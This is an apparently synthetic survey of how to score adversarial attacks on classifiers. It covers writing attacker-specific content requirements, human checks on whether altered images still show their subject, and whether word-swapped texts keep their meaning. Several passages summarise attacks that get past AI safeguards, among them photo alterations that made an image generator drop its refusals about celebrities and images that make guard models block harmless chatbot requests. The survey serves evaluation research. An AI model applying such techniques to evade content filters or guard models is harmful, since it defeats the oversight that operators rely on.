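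An attacker who can use any message can also send many and rely on whichever gets through. Gilmer and colleagues describe the simplest version, the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier is wrong anyway. In the earlier example, the filter missed 100 of the 1,000 abusive posts from the start. The usual success rate leaves these out, but a troll would use them if any abusive post will do. By drawing posts at random from the 1,000, the troll would need about ten attempts on average to get one through. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences against small changes increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

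### Accomplices, bystanders and guards

The content requirement also depends on the people who will see the altered input. The boxing fans want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate an obviously altered picture as long as they can enjoy the fight.

Other viewers are bystanders, who neither help nor resist the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who posts compromising images of a particular person to harass them. People who see the images must be able to tell who is in them. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) sets a similar requirement for text. The post must get past the moderation system while remaining recognisably harmful to human readers, and the attacker may run small surveys to learn how readers perceive it.

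When a person guards the system, the requirement concerns what that person must not notice. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door or buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is in the room and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the room is empty, any noise that works will do. The same is true of the banned visitors if nobody is watching the cameras. A tester who requires the input to seem innocent in these cases will reject attacks that would have worked.

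Zhang and colleagues require every attack to change the model's behaviour and meet an "observer constraint". This constraint depends on the attacker's aim. A seller who alters a product photograph to win an AI shopping assistant's recommendation needs the photograph to look routine to anyone who inspects it later. Someone who smuggles forbidden images past a filter needs the filter to miss them but viewers to recognise them as forbidden.

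A test by Zhang and colleagues of rules that protect public figures shows how much the wording of a requirement matters. A Google image generator refused every request to picture one of ten celebrities smoking by a pool. After small alterations to the celebrities' photographs, it accepted 86 per cent of 100 requests. From a random 15 per cent of the results, the researchers estimated that most of the pictures showed the intended person exactly, but others showed only a resemblance. As a success rate, 86 per cent is too high if the attacker needs a picture that the public will take for that celebrity, but it may be about right if a resemblance is enough.

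### Large changes that keep the content

Testers often limit the attacker to small changes to make sure that the content survives. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a platform to certify a generated picture as authentic. Its threat model allows only imperceptible changes, on the grounds that someone spreading disinformation must keep the picture's content and that visible changes alter it. Imperceptible changes do keep the content, but this threat model leaves out the many visible changes that also keep it, such as adding a logo in the corner of a fabricated scene.

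Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the gap on the MNIST digits. They took the best defence of the time, built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and replaced that budget with the content requirement that the image clearly show the original digit. Their attack changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. With no limit on how much these pixels could change, the attack defeated the defence on every image.

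A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to make the classifier err. A person can still read the digits after either attack.

Raising the budget would not solve the problem, because a budget large enough to allow these backgrounds would also allow a different digit. Distance can also overstate a change. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but the usual measures count it as a large change for most images. Gilmer and colleagues know of no obvious function that can decide whether a change has preserved the content, so the requirement has to be a question a judge can answer about each result.

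### When destruction is the aim

The altered stop sign is perhaps the most common example in papers on adversarial attacks. Someone puts a carefully computed pattern on the sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why an attacker who wants cars to crash would go to such trouble. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

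A knocked-over stop sign has lost its content. A test that requires a readable stop sign would not count this as a successful attack, even though it may have done just what the attacker wanted. A comparison with the true label would not count it either, because a car that reports no visible stop sign is correct. A comparison with the original label counts it as a success, which is the right result for this attacker.

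A better classifier can't prevent this attack, since there is nothing left to read. Gilmer and colleagues note that signs also blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack the signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The computed pattern is still useful to an attacker who needs the sign to stay readable to human drivers while automated cars miss it, perhaps so that nobody repairs it.

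Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid camera fines gains little from a licence plate that a computer misreads, because a person may check the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a clear spray intended to overexpose the picture and make the plate unreadable to everyone.

Even when the aim is clear, fooling the sign classifier may not be enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in model and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

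They suggest that memory is a major reason. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its position until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of working each time. The hiding attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), while a false sign is almost certain to be detected at least once. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less. A requirement for a road-sign attack therefore has to specify how long the error must last.

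### False alarms and lost trust

Some attackers want a filter to block things it should allow. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, would judge them unsafe. In their scenario, a competitor posts the photographs on public sites, and people download and use them in ordinary requests. The service then refuses those requests, and users lose patience with it.

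The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so Shi and colleagues tested each photograph with ten realistic requests. With full access to the model and a budget of 16/255, the success rate on one set of photographs was between 75.6 and 85.9 per cent across four guard models. Photographs prepared for one guard model fooled another at most 3.7 per cent of the time, which would suit a competitor who doesn't want to disrupt their own service.

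A tester who always asks whether the harmful content survived would score this attack at zero, because the photographs never had any. Here the attacker needs to preserve the harmless scene. If the alteration made a picture look violent, people would be less likely to use it and the guard model would be right to block it.

The victim's content may even be in a different file from the attacker's. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a user could make an ad-blocker hide another user's post by uploading an altered image to Facebook. Checking the uploaded image would reveal little about the harm, which depends on whether the other post was legitimate.

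An attack can also do damage when the classifier gives the right answer. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) considered websites where a separate detector flags texts that someone may have altered to fool the classifier, and a human moderator checks them. Rusert's attack adds words that set off the detector without changing the text's meaning or making the classifier wrong. The moderator keeps seeing needless warnings and may stop trusting the detector, or the company may stop using it.

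Across four sets of news stories and film reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of three detectors by an average of 39, 62 and 39 percentage points respectively. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because the attack rejected any word that would have misled them. Someone who counted only the classifiers' wrong answers would conclude that the attack had helped the defender.

Rusert also showed three people each text with both programs' answers and asked them whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 41 per cent of these texts, 67 per cent of texts from an ordinary attack and 87 per cent of unaltered texts. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately. It also measured disagreement on single texts, so it is only indirect evidence that a moderator would lose trust over weeks of work. The scoring is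 also odd because it counts the warnings as false even though somebody had altered the texts, on the grounds that the classifier was in no danger.

### Writing the requirement before the test

A tester who waits until the results are in can choose a requirement that produces almost any success rate. The requirement should therefore be in writing before the attack runs. Five steps are usually enough:

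1. Describe the attacker's aim as an event outside the classifier, such as a customer reading an advertisement or a car driving through a junction.
2. Decide whether the attacker needs one particular input or any input of a kind.
3. Name the people who will see the input, and state what they must recognise or fail to notice.
4. Write a yes-or-no question about the altered input that a judge can answer without knowing the classifier's answer. If the aim needs no content, say so.
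5. State what the whole system must do, and for how long.

The question then needs testing on a few obvious cases. An unaltered input should normally pass, and a blank one should fail unless the attacker aims to destroy the input.

| System and aim | Which input? | Question for the judge | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter: sell a product | any advertisement for it | Can a reader tell what is for sale and how to buy it? | deliver the message to the inbox |
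| Copyright filter: show a match to people who haven't paid | that match | Can a viewer follow the fight? | leave the stream up until the match ends |
| Road-sign reader: make only automated cars miss a stop sign | that sign | Would a driver still recognise a stop sign? | fail to register the sign at any point before the car passes |
| Road-sign reader: make cars drive through the junction | that junction | none | let the car continue without stopping |

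The spam question allows a complete rewrite but excludes a message that nobody can understand. The copyright question allows heavy cropping and a poor picture, because the viewers are accomplices, but excludes a stream that is mostly static. A knocked-over stop sign counts as a failed attack in the third row but can count as a successful one in the fourth, even though the sign and the reader's answer are the same in both.

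The fourth row also defines success by what the car does rather than by what the classifier outputs. If the car stops at the junction because of a stored map, the attack has failed even though the classifier missed the sign.

### Several aims, several scores

Defenders can object that they don't know what attackers want. Counting every wrong answer as a successful attack avoids this problem, but a content requirement seems to reintroduce it. If defenders guess wrong, they may record a real attack as a failure.

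A defender can consider more than one attacker aim. Tramèr and colleagues listed the aims of attacks on ad-blockers by considering who would benefit. Publishers and advertising networks want people to see their advertisements. Some publishers also want to detect who is using an ad-blocker, so they plant fake advertisements and check whether they disappear. Others may want to make the ad-blocker break pages so that people stop using it. Each aim requires a different test.

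Scoring an attack against several aims often takes little extra work, because the same altered inputs can be reused. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tests models that choose among options, gives separate rates for targeted and untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues did the same with photographs of ten public figures, each altered nine times, once to pass as each of the others. Four chatbots failed to name the real person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, but they named the intended person in only 22 to 54 per cent.

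The certification study similarly treats a second aim separately. Its main measure is how often the platform certifies generated pictures as authentic. An attacker could also alter authentic pictures so that the platform declines to certify them. That lowers the share of authentic pictures with a certificate but doesn't get any generated picture certified, so a single success rate for both aims would be hard to interpret.

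A list of aims can still be incomplete. Rusert presented the attack on moderators' trust as new in 2025, and a tester who had recorded only the classifier's answers would have had no data on it. If testers keep the altered inputs and the output of every part of the system, someone can later score the attack against a new aim. But the result would probably understate the danger, because the original attack did not search for inputs that served the new aim.

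## Checking whether an altered image still shows its subject

When an attack must preserve an image's subject, whoever judges the attack has to decide whether a person would still recognise that subject. Testers of image classifiers usually rely on a limit on how much the attacker may change the image instead of asking people. When researchers did ask people, they found that many of the altered images showed something else or nothing recognisable.

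### What a pixel limit measures

Testers commonly measure how much an image has changed in one of three ways: the largest change to any single pixel, the number of pixels that changed, or an overall distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. None of these measures depends on what the image shows.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They replaced the bird with a pineapple, which changed the photograph by an overall distance of 19. They also added random noise to the original at the same distance, and the result looks unchanged. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but no limit on overall distance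 can allow one and exclude the other. The same will happen in any collection with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

Limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't ensure that an image still shows its subject. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of at most 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect, so the pattern of the changes matters as well as their size.

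Pixel measures can also exaggerate a change, as with the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier. When a picture moves sideways by one pixel, each pixel takes its neighbour's value. If the picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. That is the largest change possible, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

A better measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new picture correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

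Without a measure of whether an altered image still shows its subject, any limit on the size of the change is a compromise. Testers also usually set one limit for the whole test, even though the smallest change that would turn a picture into one of another class varies from picture to picture.

### Asking people about the classifier's mistakes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how often attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 make an image unrecognisable to people. Their classifier correctly labelled 93.68 per cent of the 10,000 test photographs without an attack and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, a record at the time. They wanted to know whether people could still recognise the 2,629 images that it mislabelled under attack.

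Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the images. For each image, the labeller chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and stated a low or high confidence. The three people worked in batches of 100, at home or in their offices, over several days. They labelled the attacked images first and then the unaltered versions, for a total of 5,258 images each.

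The people's average accuracy on the attacked images works out at about 64 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4. The people did 25 per cent worse on these than on the unaltered images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 per cent.

One person's label isn't enough to judge whether an altered image still shows its subject, because people make mistakes and lucky guesses. The team therefore counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. The rule still lets some lucky guesses through, because four labellers choosing at random among ten classes would produce two or more correct answers about 5 per cent of the time.

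The team called 39 per cent of the invalid images (about 280) deceptive, meaning that the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added features of another animal or object to these images, so that a cat, for example, now looked like a bird. The other 61 per cent (about 440) were ambiguous and showed no clear object. The definition of a deceptive image is narrow because it requires people to agree with the classifier. If most people saw a dog, even a clear one, and the classifier labelled it "frog", the image would not count as deceptive.

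Bartoldson and colleagues then estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier had got right. Combined with the labellers' average accuracy on the other 2,629, this gives 90.46 per cent. They conclude that roughly 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their labels. The 727 invalid images make up only 7.3 per cent of the test set. The human error rate is higher because it also includes mistakes on images that passed the validity rule.

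The team proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark:

**revised robust accuracy = 7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 79.49 per cent**

The classifier's score rises by almost six percentage points although its answers are the same. The estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.46 per cent. (Removal is only one way to treat the 727 images, and other choices give other rates.)

The paper also supports the idea of a ceiling with a separate experiment, in which the team trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90 per cent robust accuracy, even assuming unlimited computing power and perfect training images. The match with the human figure is suggestive, but the attacks were aimed at one classifier, and the team notes that people might do worse on images designed to fool people.

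The study has several weaknesses. It used only three human labellers, all from the team that built the classifier, and any image they failed to recognise could only improve the classifier's revised score. The authors acknowledge the small number of labellers and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence. The labellers also mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The result also comes from a single benchmark, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and have little detail to lose.

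A larger problem is that nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. If the attack ruined some of those too, the classifier got credit for labels that no longer fit. Because only its mistakes were checked, the check could raise its score but not lower it.

The strength of the defence may also affect how many altered images no longer show their subject. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research that found attacked images mislead people more easily when the attack targeted a defended network. A plausible reason is that an undefended classifier can be fooled by patterns that mean nothing to a person, while an attack on a strong defence has to alter features that people also use. If so, the original label becomes a less reliable standard as defences improve.

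### Recent scores have the same problem

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 classifier first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The previous best score was 71.07 per cent, from 2023. A modified version called MeanSparse reached 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) still gives the higher figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

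On ImageNet, scores are lower even though the usual limit is only 4/255. Bunzel compared 30 defended classifiers from RobustBench and found an average robust accuracy of 46.69 per cent, against 73.12 per cent on unaltered photographs.

All of these scores treat the original label as correct, even when the alteration has ruined the image. A reader can't correct them by adding six points, because the correction for one classifier on CIFAR-10 may not hold for another, and ImageNet tests use larger photographs and a tighter limit on alterations. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how large the effect is on other benchmarks.

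### When the picture changes but the answer does not

An attack can also change what a picture shows without changing the classifier's label. Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. The change must stay within the budget, and people must see a different class in the altered image rather than something unrecognizable. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly robust classifiers still label it a 3. As in the earlier examples with bits, comparing the classifier's label with the true label is the only way to detect the error.

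They made such images from MNIST digits without using any classifier. For each digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the closest match. It then changed the original to look more like that match. One version changed as few pixels as possible, with a median of 25 out of 784 in the images that worked. Another could change every pixel, by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

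Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and the rest drawn at random from the attacked ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two, so carelessness can't explain much of the result.

The table shows the share of 100 automated attempts that changed the digit people saw and, for those attempts, how often each of two classifiers agreed with the new label. One classifier had no defence, and the other was Binary-ABS, a defended classifier from 2019.

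| Limit on the change | People saw a different digit | Undefended classifier agreed with people | Binary-ABS agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

The samples behind the last two columns are small, since most automated attempts failed to change what people saw. But the undefended classifier did better than every defended one in the study, under all three limits. At 0.4, the handmade images were much more effective than the automated ones, with 88 per cent of the handmade images changing the label people gave.

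*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives a simple example of how a defence can cause the problem. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above it white. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier appears very robust. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding dark grey strokes with a value of 0.4. People see the strokes against the black background, while the first step turns them black, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

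A classifier with a mathematical proof of robustness can still mislabel an image whose subject has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that is proven to label at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 automated images at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but matched the people's labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 handmade images, they matched the people's labels 12 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer will match the original label, even for images that now show another digit.

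Training for more robustness made the problem worse. The researchers trained classifiers to withstand changes of different sizes, up to 0.4 per pixel. The larger the changes a classifier was trained to withstand, the less often its labels matched people's on the invariance-based images. Even classifiers trained for changes of less than 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended classifier did. A defender who chooses the classifier with the best robust accuracy may therefore choose one that misses changes to an image's subject.

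Ordinary test images don't reveal this fault because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so crude features work well on them. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended classifier.

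These experiments cover only MNIST and allow changes about ten times as large as the 8/255 limit used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image task had classifiers that could withstand meaningfully large changes. They expect the same trade-off in photographs once defences become strong enough, and suggest that CIFAR-10 defences designed for changes of 32/255 may already make classifiers ignore changes that matter.

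### Choosing the question and the voting rule

Counting only valid images requires a rule for combining the labellers' answers. The rule was unusually strict in the bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, because a single image could decide who won the prize. At least three people would judge separately whether each attack image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. For each question, they could choose "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two less certain answers. To answer "definitely", a labeller had to be confident that no other labeller would say the opposite.

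An image counted only if everyone answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. It had to be a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one, so toys and paintings did not count.

| Study | Labellers | When an image counts as showing a class |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | at least three people | all are certain, and the object is large, complete and real |
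| Tramèr and colleagues | 40 people | at least 70% choose the same label |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | three people and GPT-4 | two of the four choose the original label, or one person does so with high confidence |

Suppose an attacked photograph shows a bird partly behind a branch, and one labeller in three is unsure what it is. Under the contest rule, the image is invalid and the attack fails. Under the rule of Bartoldson and colleagues, the image is valid if another labeller confidently answers "bird". The strict rule suits a contest in which defenders need protection from trick images. But it would leave out many pictures that viewers understand if it were used to measure what attackers can get past a filter.

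The contest proposal also included a check on the labellers' rejections. The organisers would publish every image with each labeller's answers, and a review board would re-examine all rejected images before awarding the prize for an unbroken defence. Without this step, labellers who were too quick to reject images could make a weak defence look unbroken.

People can also recognise the subject of an image after large, visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the researchers put geometric masks over photographs from ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, using the mask settings that had fooled some of their classifiers most often. Six people labelled 25 images at each difficulty level, with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93 per cent at every level. But choosing among ten very different classes is easier than choosing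 among a thousand, so the result may not extend to all ImageNet classes.

All of these checks test only which class a picture shows, and an attacker may need more than that. Labellers could still correctly answer "person" for the compromising photograph described earlier if the face were blurred, so they would have to say who is in the picture.

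## Checking whether an altered text still says the same thing

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph rarely changes what it shows. Suppose a film review ends "I was sorry when it was over", and a classifier correctly labels the review positive. An attack replaces "sorry" with "glad", and the classifier now labels it negative. Under the usual formula, this counts as a success. But the new sentence means the reviewer disliked the film, so the classifier is right. If the attack had instead used "sad", which keeps the original meaning, the negative label would have been wrong.

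Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that readers can always tell two different texts apart, so a tester can't rely on the change being invisible, as faint noise in an image can be. They list four conditions that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: keeping its meaning, staying grammatical, staying close to the original letter by letter, or giving readers no reason to suspect tampering. Most of the evidence on whether altered texts meet these conditions concerns the first.

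Many published attacks swap words. A program finds the words that most affect the classifier's answer, tries substitutes for them, and stops when the answer changes. The substitutes may come from a thesaurus, from a table that places words with similar uses close together, or from a language model that fills in a blank. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, warn about substitutes from language models. If the blank is the verb in "I ___ this movie", the model may fill it with "hate" as readily as "like", because both words are likely there.

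### How many successes survive a reading

Zhou and colleagues checked five word-swapping attacks with high reported success rates. Human judges and GPT-4 separately decided whether each successful example kept the original meaning, and the researchers counted those that didn't as failures.

| Attack | Raw success rate | Valid success rate, human judges | Valid success rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
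| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Faster Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |

Ranking the five attacks by the human judges' figures exactly reverses their order by raw rate. BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model, has the highest raw rate but ranks last when the altered texts have to keep their meaning. Someone who used the raw rates to choose an attack for testing a filter would therefore pick the worst of the five.

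According to the paper's summary, attacks can produce up to 87.9 per cent invalid examples. That figure is the gap between BAE's two rates, in percentage points. About 88 per cent of BAE's successes were invalid, which is almost the same figure because nearly every attempt succeeded. The two calculations differ more for A2T, where the gap is 34.9 points but 44 per cent of the successes were invalid.

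Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found similar losses with a different design. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of four collections and gave five people up to 100 successful examples from each collection. The readers, all native or highly proficient English speakers, rated whether the original and altered texts had a similar meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pair passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. Herel and colleagues then multiplied the raw success rate by the share of pairs that passed to get what they call the "real" attack success rate.

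| Texts | Raw success rate | "Real" success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 90.5% | 7.2% |

These results are for TextFooler used with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model meant to reject substitutes that change the meaning. On the Yelp reviews, only 8 of the 100 pairs passed. This is a harsher result than the paper's own summary, which says that up to 70 per cent of such examples should be discarded. The samples are small, so the film-review figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but an error of that size could not close a gap of 55 points.

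### The same label or the same meaning

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported a much better result from its own check. Human judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts without being told which were which. The labels for altered texts agreed with those for the originals 92 per cent of the time for 100 sentences from film reviews, and 85 per cent of the time for 100 examples from a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

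In the study by Herel and colleagues, only 43 per cent of TextFooler's film-review sentences passed. The two studies attacked different classifiers and asked people different questions. A review that calls a film "a dull thriller" is still negative after an attack changes it to "a dull comedy". Judges who label the altered review will agree with the original label, while judges who compare the two versions should say the meaning has changed.

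Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but may change its correct label.

Whether an altered text must keep its meaning or only its correct label depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a hostile review to count towards a film's good ratings only needs the review to stay hostile, but someone spreading a particular false claim needs the text to still make that claim.

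Altering words is also more likely to change the correct label in some tasks than in others. A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, but one badly chosen word can be enough to make two questions differ in meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced a competing attack, tested TextFooler on a task where a classifier must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Three crowd workers labelled each example, and their accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent on TextFooler's versions. In one version, "mechanical engineer" had become "mechanised engineer".

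### What to ask human raters

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking meaning, but people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues object to asking raters how "similar" two texts are, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4, the score for "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an older method that recombines altered texts, averaged 2.70.

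Very different results can produce the same average score for an attack. An average of 3.28 might mean that most examples were doubtful, or that a little over half were perfect and the rest were useless. A valid success rate needs a decision on each example, as in Herel and colleagues' study.

Their pass mark was fairly low. If three of the five readers agree that the meaning is similar and two disagree, the average is 2.6 and the pair passes. They also asked about "similar meaning" and told readers to ignore typing errors and bad grammar. These choices favour the attack, which makes the low pass rates more convincing.

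*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines each point on its scale instead of asking raters how strongly they agree that the meaning is preserved. A pair of sentences scores 0 if their meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless, 2 if some key information differs, and 3 if only details differ. It scores 4 if the meaning is essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural, and 5 if both sentences are also well formed. A tester can require at least a 3 if the attacker only needs to preserve the main message, and a 5 if the text has to look unaltered.

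As with images, people can only check the finished examples, so a program has to decide during the search which versions are acceptable.

### Counting words and measuring similarity

The simplest automatic rule limits how many words or letters an attack may change. It takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on a model that an attack could fool. But one new word reversed the meaning of the film review, and changing one digit can change the meaning of a factual claim.

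A percentage limit also lets an attack change many more words in a long text than in a short one. In Herel and colleagues' tests, TextFooler changed 13.2 per cent of the words in the film-review sentences and 10.6 per cent in the much longer Yelp reviews, yet far fewer of the Yelp reviews kept their meaning. Zhou and colleagues found that in longer texts, more changed words tended to go with a worse score for meaning. They found no such relation in the shortest texts, phrases from film reviews.

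Many attacks use a similarity score to check that an altered text keeps its meaning. A sentence encoder such as USE turns the original and the altered text into two lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows. The score depends on the angle between the arrows and is 1 if they point the same way. The tester sets a threshold, and the attack may use only altered texts that score above it.

Herel and colleagues show how a similarity threshold can fail. USE gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" but only 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad". They trace the fault to training, because such models learn largely by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings, and opposites often appear in the same surroundings.

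Herel and colleagues built an encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled texts, including film and business reviews, so that it would place words indicating opposite labels far apart. It scored the "bad" pair at 0.63 and the "tasty" pair at 0.95. With this encoder, TextFooler's "real" success rate on the Yelp reviews rose from 7.2 to 36.7 per cent, although its raw rate fell slightly. More than half of the successful Yelp examples still failed the human check.

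*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) notes that swapping one word affects the score less as a text gets longer. A threshold that catches a reversed meaning in a sentence may miss it in a page. TextFooler tries to avoid this by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change.

Studies disagree on how well these scores match human opinion. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared three attacks and found that its automatic scores for meaning generally agreed with human ratings. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared runs of words, did worse, giving high scores to one attack's Yelp reviews that people considered poor paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues compared four newer similarity measures with their own validity scores and found weak correlations overall, none above 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. For BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word, the correlation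 ranged from about 0.16 on short film-review phrases to 0.69 on full-length film reviews. A threshold that works on one collection of texts may therefore be nearly useless on another.

### What a stricter threshold does

Raising the similarity threshold removes many bad examples. Morris and colleagues made a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, with higher thresholds chosen to match human judgements and a grammar checker that rejected texts with new errors. People judged that TFAdjusted's texts kept their meaning better than TextFooler's, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20.

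It would be a mistake to conclude that all of the lost successes were invalid. A strict threshold also rejects good examples, as Zhou and colleagues found when they varied it for four attacks on film-review sentences. Here GPT-4 judged which successes were valid:

| Rule during the search | Raw success rate | Valid success rate | Share of successes that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's usual rules | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% |
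| USE similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| USE similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% |

At the strictest setting, three-quarters of the successes were valid, but the attacks found far fewer valid examples than under their usual rules. A defender who saw only the 4.7 per cent figure might think the classifier was robust, even though the same attacks with looser rules fooled it with valid texts about a quarter of the time.

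Different thresholds can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler's rules were looser. TextFooler accepted substitute words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

### When the search fools the checker

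Similarity models are machine-learning models too, so they make mistakes that a search can find. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a second-order adversarial example. In one of his examples, the classifier must decide whether a statement follows from the fact that two bearded men are sitting side by side. The attack changes the statement from one about two men sitting to one about two women standing. The classifier correctly answers that the new statement contradicts the fact, but the similarity model still accepts the change. An ordinary test would count this as the classifier's error, although only the similarity model was wrong.

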